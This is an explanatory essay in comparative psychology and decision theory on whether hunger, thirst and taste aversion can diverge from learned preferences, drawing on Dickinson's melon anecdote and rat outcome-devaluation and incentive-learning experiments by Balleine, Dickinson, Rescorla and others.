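# Can learned preferences diverge from hunger, thirst and other basic drives, and which should a model of an agent use?

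## Drives, preferences and the question of whether they can separate

People and other animals eat, drink and avoid things partly because of bodily conditions such as hunger and thirst, and partly because of what they have learned to prefer. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, usually describes an agent by a single ranking of outcomes and leaves open where the ranking comes from. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how bodily conditions influence what an animal works for, and whether these conditions and learned preferences can motivate different actions at once.

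The psychologist Anthony Dickinson once ate watermelon for the first time, drank red wine shortly afterwards and got mild poisoning. The next day he woke thirsty and walked back to the melon stall. His appetite faded when he saw the cut slices, and when he managed a bite he discovered that he had an aversion to the fruit. In a 1993 chapter with his colleague Bernard Balleine, he reported that he had not eaten it since. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill quotes the story in his lecture notes *Preference vs Aversion* and uses it to pose a puzzle. If Dickinson was already averse to melon when he woke, it is hard to see why he set out for the stall. But if he wasn't, it is also hard to see how looking at perfectly good fruit and taking a bite could have made him so.

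Butterfill defends the view that there are at least two kinds of motivational state, drives and preferences, with distinct roles in explaining behaviour. Drives inform preferences only indirectly, if at all, so an agent can hunger for a food it does not desire to eat, or desire a food to which it is averse. He rejects the view that drives and preferences form one system for selecting actions. On that view, unless something goes badly wrong, being hungry for a food means desiring it, and being averse to a food means having no desire for it. Dickinson's experience with the melon fits Butterfill's view easily. His aversion had formed overnight but had not yet changed his preference, so he still went to the stall and noticed the aversion only once the melon was in front of him.

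The story cannot settle the question, because a defender of the single system can reply that Dickinson did not know, when he woke, how melon would now taste to him. He had ranked it from his memory of the previous day's melon, and he corrected the ranking on new evidence, as he would have corrected a mistake about the stall's opening hours. Testing this reply requires control over what the agent has eaten, when, and in what bodily condition, which is why most of the evidence comes from rats. The reply still partly applies to those experiments, since a rat too can only go by what it has tasted so far.

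### What counts as a drive

A primary motivational state, or drive, is a state such as hunger, thirst, satiety or aversion that is tied to a bodily need and that learning changes only within limits. A learned preference is a ranking of outcomes that an agent has acquired through experience and that guides actions chosen for their results. Butterfill's slides *Two Kinds of Motivational State* give the examples of preferring chocolate to rhubarb and lime to lemon. Such preferences change with experience and even with fashion, and may reverse.

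Dickinson learned his aversion to melon through an illness, which makes aversion seem unusual among the drives. But the aversion serves a bodily need, protection against poison, and the learning behind it is unusually narrow. *Tilting at the paper mills of Academe* (Garcia, 1981) describes an experiment in which thirsty rats licked a drinking spout and each lick brought either a sweet taste or a clicking light. The experimenters punished the drinking with a shock to the feet or with illness from X-rays. Shock led the rats to avoid bright, noisy water but not sweet water, while illness made them averse to the sweet taste. The kind of harm determined which cue the rats learned about. In people, according to a textbook by Michael Domjan that Butterfill quotes, a food aversion can form against the person's own conclusions about what caused the illness, so Dickinson could have blamed the wine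 and still become averse to melon.

Hunger involves some learning. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) cites work in which food-deprived rat pups did not look for food unless they had already eaten while deprived. The same was true of thirst and water. The looser definition of a drive above, based on bodily need and limits on learning, is therefore better than defining a drive as "unlearned".

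The word "preference" is more ambiguous. A stated preference is what an agent says it wants or likes. A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from the agent's choices. A learned preference is a state of the agent that may or may not show in what it says or chooses. If asked on waking, Dickinson would presumably have said that he wanted melon. His walk to the stall also reveals a preference for melon, but what he did when he got there reveals the opposite.

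Whether preferences can diverge from drives depends on what preferences are. Thoma reports in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophical decision theorists take preferences to be mental states that do not reduce to choice, while a behavioural interpretation is still common in economics. If preference is just a pattern in choice, a drive can hardly diverge from it, because the pattern includes the agent's choices whatever motivated them. The divergence Butterfill has in mind requires preferences to be states that help to produce choices. Some would deny that such settled states exist. The psychologist Nick Chater, whom Butterfill quotes in the slides *dual process theory contra decision theory*, holds that no way of asking people could uncover what they really want, because their underlying desires do not exist.

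Stated and revealed preferences can also differ for ordinary reasons. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) discusses two earlier experiments in which people learned to press keys for two foods and then ate one of them until they were full. Average ratings of that food's pleasantness fell, yet most participants did not adjust their pressing. They knew they would not have to eat their winnings during the test, so their pressing need not reflect a motive that conflicted with satiety. Some may have wanted the food for later, and others may have pressed because the alternative was to sit and do nothing.

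### Preference orderings and expected utility

In decision theory a preference is a relation between options. Write a ⪰ b for "the agent likes a at least as much as b". The standard definition, which Butterfill takes from a game theory textbook in *What Are Preferences?*, requires the relation to be

- complete: for any a and b, either a ⪰ b or b ⪰ a (or both, if the agent is indifferent);
- transitive: whenever a ⪰ b and b ⪰ c, also a ⪰ c.

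The definition also requires that a ⪰ a, which follows from completeness when an option is compared with itself. Completeness excludes an agent that has no ranking at all of melon against bread. Transitivity excludes one that strictly prefers melon to water, water to bread and bread to melon. A theorist who attributes a single complete and transitive ranking to the whole agent assumes a system-level ordering, whatever mix of motives produces the agent's behaviour.

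Most actions have uncertain results, so the theory also needs numbers. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) gives the example of someone in a kitchen who believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. Chocolate has a value of 10 for this person and the fridge itself a value of 0, so opening the fridge is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If we extend the example with a cupboard that is certain to hold a biscuit worth 6, opening the fridge is still the better choice.

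Suppose the last chocolate bar made this person ill and another would taste disgusting to them, so its value ought to be −5. The fridge is then worth 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, and the cupboard is the better choice. The formula doesn't specify when the 10 changes to −5. If drives and preferences form one system, the value changes as soon as the aversion has formed. If they are two systems, the person may keep calculating with 10 and opening the fridge until they taste chocolate again and correct the value. This value is the incentive value of chocolate, meaning the worth an agent currently assigns to an outcome when deciding whether to work for it.

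The utility function can also include the agent's bodily state, as u(o, s). With this state-dependent utility, food is worth more when s is hunger than when s is satiety. According to Rigoli, current theories of decision-making typically assume something like this, with evolution having settled that food is an incentive for a hungry animal. The notation is harmless, but it leaves open the disputed question of whether an agent that has just become full uses the value for fullness or an old value it learned while hungry. Evidence on this question can count against a particular use of decision theory, but it cannot refute the theory itself, which Butterfill, in *Dual Process Theory Opposes Decision Theory?*, treats as a model with several possible applications.

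### Telling a goal-directed action from a habit

When a rat presses a lever that delivers food, the press could be a goal-directed action, a habit or a Pavlovian response. A goal-directed action depends on knowledge of its outcome and on the outcome's current incentive value. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) connects this with the everyday psychology of belief and desire: the rat presses because it believes that pressing brings pellets and it wants pellets. A habit is a response that a stimulus triggers because the response was rewarded in the presence of that stimulus before, regardless of what the outcome is worth now. A Pavlovian response is a response to a signal that has accompanied an outcome, whether or not the response ever produced that outcome. For example, Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of the bell even though salivating had never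 brought the food.

Purposeful and Pavlovian behavior can look the same to an observer. De Wit and Dickinson discuss the example of an animal approaching a food bowl. The approach looks purposeful, but it turned out to be Pavlovian because its consequences did not control it.

The usual test is outcome devaluation. After training, the experimenter lowers the value of the outcome, through illness or satiety, and checks whether the trained action declines. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first such experiment, by Adams and Dickinson in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then repeatedly gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. A second group received the pellets and the illness at separate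 times. The first group came to eat fewer pellets and, when returned to the lever, pressed it less than the second group did.

In that last stage the lever produced nothing, which makes it an extinction test, and the inference depends on this. If presses had still delivered pellets, even a rat pressing from pure habit would have slowed down, because the bad result of each press would have weakened its tendency to press. The decline would not show what the rat knew beforehand. Without pellets, the rat cannot learn anything new about them during the test. Both groups will slow down somewhat because pressing no longer produces pellets, so the relevant result is the difference between them. If the rats with the bad pellets press less, they must be combining two things they learned on separate occasions, that pressing yields pellets and that pellets are now bad. A habit contains no information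 about the outcome, so devaluation should not affect it. Some pressing did survive devaluation in these early studies, and Dickinson later recalled, in a passage that Butterfill quotes in the slides *minor action puzzle*, that he and his colleagues had attributed this remaining pressing to habit.

Devaluation can also weaken Pavlovian responses, so a decline in responding during extinction rules out a pure habit but does not prove that the action was goal-directed. To test for that, experimenters also change the relation between the response and the food and check whether responding changes with it. If responding does not decline after devaluation, the action may be habitual, or the devaluation may not have worked. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues ran a version with money instead of food, in which one of two outcomes came to mean a loss. Of the 107 students they analysed, about half had trained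 for one day and half for three. Most adjusted their responses, and the length of training made no detectable difference. Habit-like pressing was more frequent where the devaluation had been less effective.

A rat that keeps pressing for a food that made it ill could therefore be acting from habit, or it could be goal-directed but still using the food's old value. To find out which, experimenters can let some of the rats taste the food again before the extinction test. Tasting should reduce the pressing only if the pressing depended on the old value. Psychologists call this updating "incentive learning", in which an animal assigns an outcome a new incentive value by consuming it in a given motivational state.

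### Hull and Tolman

The idea that an animal must find out what an outcome is worth in each state is older than these experiments, and it grew up in opposition to the most influential drive theory of its day. Clark Hull, an American psychologist, proposed in 1943 that hunger, thirst and the rest all feed one general drive. In Burton and Balleine's summary, the strength of a response is the product of habit strength and drive:

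E = H × D

In Hull's theory, a fall in drive acts as a reward and strengthens whatever response came before it. His product of habit and drive has no term for what the animal expects to get, so the rat in his model has habits and a level of arousal but no ranking of outcomes.

The theory predicted that, because all needs feed the same D, one need could replace another or add to it. This held up to a point. Rats that had learned a response while hungry kept it up when thirsty, and even a mild shock to the feet could help to sustain responding. Burton and Balleine write that beyond that point both substitution and addition broke down. A weaker version of the idea is still in use. Niv (2007), in *Cost Benefit Tonic Phasic*, distinguishes the directing effects of motivation from its energising effects, and links the energising effects to the background level of the brain chemical dopamine.

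Edward Tolman held that animals learn attachments, which he called "cathexes", between a drive and the particular things that serve it. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, see incentive learning as similar in some respects. In the slides for *Preference vs Aversion*, Butterfill argues that an explanation much like "I ate your dinner because I was hungry" is less direct than it seems. On Tolman's approach, it leaves out the step in which the speaker learned what dinner is worth to a hungry person.

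Hull and Tolman differ over how a rat that learned to press a lever for food while hungry will behave when tested full and in extinction, with no food delivered. For Hull, pressing should drop because drive (D) has dropped. On Tolman's approach, the rat should press as before unless it has eaten that food while full. Balleine found the second result in 1992, and *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, replicated it. Hunger and thirst therefore seem unable to set the value of a goal by themselves. But Hull was not entirely wrong, because Dickinson and Balleine concluded that drives also affect behaviour by a Pavlovian route, through signals that have accompanied the food, and that this route needs no earlier experience of the food in the present state. Burton and Balleine add that habits also respond directly to changes in drive.

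If that is right, we need to explain why two separate motivational systems agree as often as they do, since thirsty people generally want water. Butterfill calls this an interface problem. Incentive learning must be part of the answer, because an adult has been thirsty thousands of times and has had ample chance to learn what water is worth in that state. We would then expect drives and preferences to separate mainly when someone has little experience of a food or bodily state, as with Dickinson, who had eaten water melon only once.

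Anyone modeling such an agent has to choose what the model's utilities represent. If they represent learned preferences, the model predicts Dickinson's walk to the stall but not his recoil, and if they represent drives, it predicts the recoil but not the walk. A single preference ordering for the whole system preserves the mathematics of decision theory, but it has to rank melon high at home and low at the stall. A model with two linked systems can accommodate both the walk and the recoil, but the modeler then has to explain the link and gives up any simple answer to what the agent wanted that morning.

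## Rats that keep working for a food that made them ill

In the first devaluation experiment, Adams and Dickinson paired sucrose pellets with illness several times. From the second pairing on, the rats were eating food that had already made them ill, so they could discover that they now disliked the pellets before they went back to the lever. They then pressed the lever less, which could have been due to the aversion itself or to this discovery. In a 1991 paper, Balleine and Dickinson separated the two by pairing sucrose with illness only once and then controlling what the rats drank before the test.

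### The 1991 experiment

Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for a sucrose solution in a single session. Every rat then received lithium chloride, the drug Adams and Dickinson had used. Some were injected immediately after the session, which made them averse to sucrose, and the others were injected too late for an aversion to form. Some rats from each condition then drank sucrose again, while the rest drank only water. All the rats then returned to the lever for an extinction test. Balleine and colleagues review the experiment in their 2005 paper, and Butterfill's slides for *Preference vs Aversion* name the four groups, where IMM means immediate illness and DEL means delayed illness.

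| Group | Illness | Drink before the test | Pressing in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMM/SUC | immediate | sucrose | reduced |
| IMM/H2O | immediate | water | not reduced |
| DEL/SUC | delayed | sucrose | not reduced |
| DEL/H2O | delayed | water | not reduced |

The conclusion that aversion alone did not lower pressing depends on comparing IMM/H2O with DEL/H2O. Of these two groups, only IMM/H2O had an aversion to sucrose, but their pressing did not detectably differ. The IMM/SUC rats had the same illness at the same time as the IMM/H2O rats, and they pressed less only because they had tasted sucrose again. The DEL/SUC group rules out the possibility that free sucrose before the test puts any rat off pressing. Balleine and colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments published in 1992.

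The illness did work on the rats in IMM/H2O. Once rats could earn sucrose again, it no longer rewarded pressing in those injected immediately, though it still did in those injected after a delay. The rats also had to push open a panel to reach the magazine, the recess where the sucrose arrived. Across these experiments, averse rats pushed the panel less whether or not they had tasted sucrose again. A rat that had drunk only water therefore kept pressing the lever for sucrose at the usual rate but pushed the panel less to collect it.

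If we look only at the lever, a defender of a single motivational system can reply as in the case of Dickinson's melon, that the rat was going by its last taste. The panel is harder to explain this way. In expected-utility terms, both actions get their worth from the same sucrose:

EU(press) = P(sucrose | press) × u(sucrose)

EU(push) = P(sucrose | push) × u(sucrose)

Both products should fall if the aversion has lowered u(sucrose), and neither should otherwise. If only one falls, either the rat has two values for sucrose or it chooses at least one of the actions without calculating a value.

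Habit doesn't explain why the rats kept pressing the lever. They had pressed for sucrose in only one session, and those in IMM/SUC pressed less after tasting sucrose again, without any new training on the lever. Habit looks more plausible in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, where rats chose between levers for saccharin and cocaine. Three days of pairing saccharin with illness cut their intake from about 27 ml to about 4 ml, so they had plenty of opportunity to discover the aversion. In extinction they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, and no less than rats without the aversion did. Unlike the rats in 1991, they hadn't changed their behavior after tasting the food again.

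### Why the rats had to taste the sucrose again

Balleine and Dickinson designed the experiment to decide between two accounts of how illness lowers the value of a food. On the signalling account, sucrose becomes a signal of illness, so the rat stops pressing because it expects sucrose and then sickness. If a single pairing of sucrose with illness has any effect, it should be enough to create this signal, so the IMM/H2O rats should have pressed less. The IMM/SUC result is also hard to explain on this account. These rats drank sucrose a second time without becoming ill, which should have weakened the signal and, if anything, made them press more again.

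The alternative draws on John Garcia's theory of taste aversion and has two steps. First, the illness links the rat's representation of sucrose to the bodily processes that the illness set off. This link is latent, meaning that it does not affect how much the rat values sucrose. Second, when the rat drinks sucrose again, the link produces an unpleasant reaction, and the rat registers that reaction and gives sucrose a lower incentive value. Dickinson and Balleine describe this as "learning about one's own reactions to primary incentives", in a passage quoted in Butterfill's slides *An Interface Problem*. Butterfill uses it to explain why rats and people are aware of hunger and revulsion. This awareness keeps preferences connected to bodily needs, though only loosely.

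If this account is right, tasting the food should matter only because of the reaction it produces. A follow-up experiment tested this with ondansetron, a drug that suppresses nausea. The experimenters first showed that ondansetron weakened rats' aversion to a taste, whether the rats received the drug before the lithium or later, before they met the taste again. They then trained thirsty rats in one session to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sucrose and the other for salt water. After an injection of lithium, each rat tasted both solutions again, one under ondansetron and the other after an injection without the drug. When the rats could choose between the two actions, with neither action earning anything, they more often performed the one that had earned the solution they tasted under ondansetron.

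Each rat served as its own comparison, so a general difference in thirst or activity cannot explain the result. Both solutions had preceded the same illness, and the rat had tasted both again. They differed in how bad they seemed when the rat tasted them again, and this was enough to change what it later worked for.

The experimenters also ran the choice test both with and without ondansetron. If the rats were choosing during the test by feeling slightly sick at the thought of the outcome, ondansetron should have removed that feeling and evened out the two actions. The preference was the same with or without the drug, which suggests that the rats had stored a value when they tasted the solutions and were relying on that memory.

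It is less clear how far this mechanism extends beyond nausea. According to *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*, a rat has to taste a food again to discover that it has become disgusting, but no study had explicitly tested whether other digestive trouble, such as the effects of lactose malabsorption, can devalue a food in this way. An animal might learn to avoid a food that gives it cramps without finding the taste disgusting. Tasting the food again would then produce no new reaction to the taste, and the account above would not explain how the food lost its value.

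### Where the new value is stored

If incentive value is a memory, brain damage might remove the memory while leaving the reaction to food intact. Balleine and Dickinson (2000) tested this in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, using rats with damage to the part of the insular cortex that processes taste. The hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain for food pellets and a solution of maltodextrin, a carbohydrate made from starch. The damage did not slow this learning.

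The experimenters then lowered the value of one food by letting the rats eat it until they were full. Rats with intact brains favour the action that earns the other food. In the lesioned rats this preference was weaker in extinction, when no food came and they had to remember what each food was worth, but it was normal when the actions produced food. A second experiment found no sign that the lesioned rats had trouble learning which action earned which food. In a third, rats were given a chance at incentive learning while they were not hungry. The lesioned rats did not use what they should have learned, but again only in extinction. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that this region helps to store a food's taste in memory, along with the value the rat has assigned to the food.

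The main reason to think that the lesions impaired memory is that the rats showed no deficit when food was present. A rat that could no longer taste the difference between the foods, or no longer cared about being full, should have done badly in both kinds of test. The lesions may still have affected taste somewhat. *Extensive Lesions in Rat Insular Cortex Significantly Disrupt Taste Sensitivity to NaCl* reports that large lesions in the region made rats less sensitive to two salts. The lesions also disrupted an aversion to sucrose that the rats had acquired from a single pairing before surgery. In two earlier studies from the same laboratory, rats given two pairings with salt kept their aversion after similar lesions, so a weak aversion may be easier to lose.

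*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, which presents a computer model of the brain systems involved, lists studies in which insular lesions impaired devaluation whether they were made before or after the rats learned the actions. The insula therefore seems to be needed for more than the initial training. But Balleine and Dickinson changed the value of food through satiety and hunger, so applying their result to a food that caused illness requires assuming that the brain stores both kinds of change in the same way.

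### Rescorla's challenge

The psychologist Robert Rescorla published results in 1992 and 1994 that seemed to contradict the 1991 experiment. He trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. He then paired one of the foods with illness once and let the rats choose between the two actions, neither of which now produced food. The rats performed less of the action that had earned the food paired with illness, even though they had no chance to taste it again.

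The number of pairings cannot explain the disagreement, because Rescorla used a single pairing, as Balleine and Dickinson had. It does matter for interpreting other studies, in which researchers often repeat the pairing to make sure that the aversion is strong. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, for example, rats went through five cycles in which they received one food followed by lithium and another followed by a harmless injection. Every cycle after the first gave them another chance to taste the devalued food. A drop in responding after such training is good evidence that the action depends on the value of its outcome, but it doesn't show whether the aversion alone would have been enough to cause the drop.

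Whether rats keep working for the food may also depend on how ill it made them. Paredes-Olay and López (2002), in *Lithium-induced outcome devaluation in instrumental conditioning*, compared doses of 3.0 and 1.5 milliequivalents of lithium chloride per kilogram of body weight. The higher dose reduced responding in extinction and the lower one did not. The effect depended on the total amount of lithium, not on how concentrated the solution was. This makes pain a less likely explanation, since a concentrated solution might hurt when injected and rats could learn about pain differently from nausea.

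Balleine and colleagues proposed that the panel was the important difference between their experiments and Rescorla's. Their rats had to push the panel to reach the food after pressing the lever, whereas Rescorla's could go straight from the lever or chain to an open magazine. His rats' lever presses were therefore as close to the food as the panel pushes in the 1991 experiment, and panel pushes had always declined without any further tasting. The proposal also fitted the finding that removing the panel had made lever pressing directly sensitive to changes in hunger and thirst.

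To test the idea with illness, they fixed the panel open and trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to press the lever and then pull the chain, and half did the reverse. After many sessions with water as the reward, the rats had one 30-minute session with sucrose. Eight received lithium immediately afterwards and the other eight six hours later. The rats had evidently learned the order, since they were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, but performing the second did not make the first more likely.

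In extinction the next day, the immediate illness reduced the late action (F = 11.9) but not the early one (F below 1). F compares the difference between groups with the variation among rats, and with this many rats it must exceed about 4.6 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The test of whether illness affected the two actions differently gave an F of 5.5, which is narrowly significant. With eight rats in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect on the early action. When the rats later earned sucrose again, both groups began at similar rates, but the averse rats quickly cut back on both actions.

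In the second experiment, all 16 rats were made ill immediately after the sucrose session. The next day, eight of them received 30 small drops of sucrose in the chamber, with the lever and chain removed, and the other eight received 30 drops of water. In extinction, the rats that had drunk sucrose performed fewer early actions than those that had drunk water (F = 7.0), while the late action did not differ. Both groups reduced their responding to a similar extent when they could earn sucrose again, which suggests that the drops of sucrose had not strengthened the aversion by reminding the rats of it.

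The dose in these experiments was 20 ml per kilogram of a 0.15 molar solution, or 3.0 milliequivalents per kilogram. This equals the higher dose that Paredes-Olay and López found effective, yet the early action was unaffected until the rats tasted sucrose again. A strong illness is therefore not enough to devalue every action that leads to the food. The position of the action explains a good deal, but Rescorla's experiments also differed in other ways that may matter. His rats were hungry instead of thirsty and chose between two foods, and a choice may reveal a small loss of value that a measure of one action would miss.

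### One value or two processes

The difference between early and late actions could also be explained without two motivational systems. In the second experiment, tasting sucrose was enough to reduce the early action, which rules out the explanation that rats perform it only to get to the late one, without any thought of sucrose. Another explanation is that a rat may represent the outcome more precisely as it gets closer to the food, so that a change in value has more effect there. Balleine and colleagues object that it is unclear why tasting sucrose again should make the representation attached to the early action more precise.

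Balleine had proposed a better single-process explanation in 2001, based on different features of the sucrose. The late action happens just before the sucrose arrives and becomes associated with its most noticeable features, perhaps its sweetness, while the early action becomes associated with less noticeable ones. Illness mainly makes the noticeable features aversive, so only the late action declines at first. When the rat drinks the sucrose again, it encounters all the features together. The aversion then spreads to the less noticeable ones, and the early action declines too. This explanation fits both experiments without assuming that aversion and preference belong to separate systems.

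On the two-process explanation, Pavlovian learning strengthens the late action. The lever or chain nearest the food becomes a signal for it, and seeing that signal encourages the rat to respond. Illness removes this encouragement immediately. The early action is helped little by the signal and depends on the stored incentive value, which changes only when the rat tastes the food. Butterfill defends a similar division in his notes for *Preference vs Aversion*, proposing that drives directly influence only processes triggered by a stimulus, not those guided by expectations about an action's outcome.

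Balleine and colleagues cite two further studies in favour of separate processes. In 2003 Corbit and Balleine found that a signal for food, which the rats had learned about separately, increased the late action but not the early one, while incentive learning changed only the early action. In 2001 Corbit, Muir and Balleine damaged two parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. Damage to its shell abolished the influence of Pavlovian signals but left rats sensitive to devaluation by satiety. Damage to its core abolished that sensitivity but left the influence of the signals intact. The explanation in terms of features would need some addition to cover these results, which gives the two-process explanation an advantage, though Balleine and colleagues left the question open.

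The original claim that a rat must taste a food again before illness can reduce its work for that food was too general. It holds up for actions at least one step away from the food, but Rescorla showed that it fails for some actions closer to it. A rat can therefore still work towards a food it is already averse to, much as Dickinson set out for a melon stall some distance away. Butterfill thinks his view holds for humans too, but experiments on thirsty and hungry rats can't establish that.

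## Rats whose hunger or thirst changes after training

An illness gives a rat a new aversion, so it may not be surprising that the rat has to discover it. But an adult rat has been hungry, thirsty and full many times. If these states set the value of food directly, a change in them should immediately change what the rat works for.

Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson, in papers published in 1988 and 1989, tested whether thirst directly changes the value of foods to rats. They trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for a sucrose solution and the other for food pellets, and then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. Sucrose solution relieves thirst, unlike dry pellets. If thirst directly changes the value of each food, rats that had pressed the lever for sucrose should now press it more than rats that had pressed it for pellets. *Incentive learning and the motivational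 control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports that they did so when neither action produced food any longer, but only if they had already consumed both foods while thirsty. The other rats pressed the lever about equally whichever food it had earned.

Balleine varied the level of hunger in a 1992 experiment. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for pellets, and half of them had eaten the same pellets earlier while full. After the last training session, he let some rats from each half eat freely, kept the others hungry, and tested them all in extinction. Full rats pressed less than hungry rats only if they had previously eaten the pellets while full. The other full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones. Balleine found the same pattern with a maltodextrin solution.

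He also tested rats that went from full to hungry, as Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) describe in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*. The rats learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while full, then returned to the lever hungry. Hunger did not make them press more unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. This result is hard to reconcile with Hull's general drive, which should have increased pressing regardless of what the rats knew about the food.

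The same pattern appears with temperature. In 1979 Hendersen and Graham taught rats in a hot chamber to avoid the heat from a lamp, then tested them in the cold, where the heat should have been welcome. The rats avoided it as much as before unless they had already been exposed to the lamp in the cold, in which case they avoided it less.

### Four groups of thirsty rats

Lopez and colleagues asked whether rats also have to learn what a drink is worth when they are no longer thirsty. They ran two experiments with 16 rats each and combined the results. The experiments differed only in the drink, which was a lemon-flavoured maltodextrin solution in one and a sucrose solution with a little bitter quinine in the other.

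For six days the rats alternated between a day of high thirst, after 22.5 hours without water, and a day with free access to water. Half the rats tasted the solution on three of the thirsty days, and the other half tasted it on three of the days with water. All of them then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. After the last training session, half the rats from each condition got free access to water and the rest stayed thirsty. The next day they had a 30-minute extinction test. The first word in each group's name gives the level of thirst when the rats tasted the solution before training, and the second gives the level at the test.

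| Group | Thirst at first tasting | Thirst at test | Pressing in extinction, as % of last training session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low/Low | low | low | 40 |
| High/Low | high | low | 107 |
| Low/High | low | high | 66 |
| High/High | high | high | 53 |

Lopez and colleagues had planned three comparisons. The Low/Low rats pressed significantly less than the other three groups combined (F = 4.84, against a 5 per cent threshold of about 4.3). The two groups that were thirsty at the test did not differ significantly from each other or, combined, from High/Low. The number of presses showed the same pattern.

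With eight rats in each group, the experiment could have missed a small drop in pressing, so the nonsignificant results are weak evidence by themselves. But the High/Low rats tended to press more than the thirsty rats, so there is no sign of the drop that a direct effect of thirst would produce.

The High/Low figure of 107 per cent is odd, though. It is about 47 points above the average of the two thirsty groups, while Low/Low is about 35 points below the average of the other three groups. If both comparisons use the same estimate of variation among rats, the larger difference should also be significant, with an F of nearly 8, but Lopez and colleagues report an F below 1. One of the published numbers may be a misprint, and a High/Low figure nearer 70 per cent would fit the tests much better. The High/Low figure matters because it raises the average with which Low/Low is compared. The Low/Low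 rats were only 13 points below High/High.

In the second half of the paper, Lopez and colleagues let each rat taste one solution while thirsty and the other while not thirsty, then trained it to earn one by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. Twelve of the 36 rats never learned to pull the chain, leaving 24. At the end of training, the rats performed the two actions at nearly equal rates, about six times a minute. When they had free access to water and neither action earned anything, they did less of the action that had earned the solution they had tasted while not thirsty (F = 5.18).

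This design also avoids a problem in the first two experiments. A rat that has earned a drink in a chamber comes to associate the chamber with that drink, and the association might affect how vigorously it presses. In this experiment the chamber was paired equally with both solutions, so the association could not make the rats favour one action over the other. They must have relied on knowing which action earned which solution.

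The rats seem to have learned the solution's value in a particular state, rather than one value for all states. Tasting the solution without thirst had no detectable effect on pressing when the rats were thirsty again, as the two thirsty groups show. In the notation of state-dependent utility, u(o, s), tasting the solution sets its value in one state and leaves its values in other states unchanged. Lopez and colleagues contrast their result with a 1968 study by Revusky, in which rats drank relatively more of a flavour they had tasted when very thirsty, whether or not they were thirsty at the test.

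Lopez and Paredes-Olay repeated the work, this time making rats thirstier after training. Of 32 rats, 28 learned to press a lever while they had free access to water. When presses were no longer rewarded, thirst increased pressing only in rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. This group pressed significantly more than the other three groups combined (F = 5.36). A second experiment with two levers gave a similar result, but six of its 16 rats failed to learn and the difference among the remaining ten was small.

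### The lever and the food magazine

The rats in these experiments also had to push open a flap or panel to reach the magazine. In Balleine's 1992 experiment, rats changed how often they did this as soon as their hunger changed, but they changed their rate of lever pressing only after they had eaten the food in the new state. Niv, Dayan and Joel, in *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, cite this experiment as one of several in which visits to the magazine changed directly with the animal's state or the value of the food.

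Both responses came from the same rats, trained with the same food, and neither produced food during the test. Full rats kept working for pellets at the old rate but made less effort to collect them. As with the panel in the illness experiments, this is hard to explain with a single value for the food. The hunger result is in some ways easier to interpret, because the experimenter does nothing to the food and the rat has no new illness to connect with it.

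Burton and Balleine attribute the difference to how each response is connected to the drives. In Pavlovian learning, the animal links a signal to a representation of food that is already connected to the brain's systems for hunger or thirst, so the signal's effect weakens as soon as hunger falls. The representation that guides a goal-directed action has no such direct connection, so its value doesn't change until the animal eats again. On this explanation, opening the magazine is largely a Pavlovian response to a place associated with food.

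Pushing the flap is also closer to the food than pressing the lever, and perhaps only this closeness matters. Lever pressing follows hunger and thirst directly once the panel is gone, so levers as such are not special. Chains of two actions allow a better test because they let the experimenter compare similar responses that differ mainly in position. According to Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, the first action in such a chain is less sensitive to general changes in motivational state than the second. The experiments with illness had shown a similar difference.

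So nearness to the food explains part of the difference between the lever and the magazine. But the same animal, working for the same food, still makes one response that follows the drive and another that doesn't. Nearness also doesn't explain what makes the later response sensitive to the drive. A Pavlovian process is a reasonable candidate, given Corbit and Balleine's finding about signals for food.

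A task without a lever provides similar evidence. Lopez and Paredes-Olay describe a 1996 study in which Perks and Clifton gave rats food in one place and fluid in another. The rats later preferred whichever place suited their current hunger or thirst, whether or not they had consumed the food or fluid in that state before. Since going to a place that has accompanied food can be a Pavlovian response, the result fits the explanation above. However, a response that changes as soon as a drive does isn't necessarily Pavlovian. Calling it Pavlovian requires separate evidence, such as evidence that the response persists when it no longer helps to get the food.

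### What changes with longer training

If goal-directed actions turn into habits with practice, then after longer training, tasting the food again should no longer affect how much rats press. Dickinson and colleagues found something like this in their 1995 replication of Balleine's experiment. After moderate training, full rats pressed less if they had previously eaten the pellets while full, but after longer training this made no difference.

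Their further experiments make habit a less convincing explanation. In one, the change came from the rats' longer experience of eating pellets while hungry, not from earning them by pressing. In another, rats with long training ate more of the pellets while full than in the earlier experiments, and this time they pressed less at the test. Extra tasting should not have weakened a pure habit. The rats seem more likely to have had a well-supported estimate of the pellets' value, which took more contrary evidence to change.

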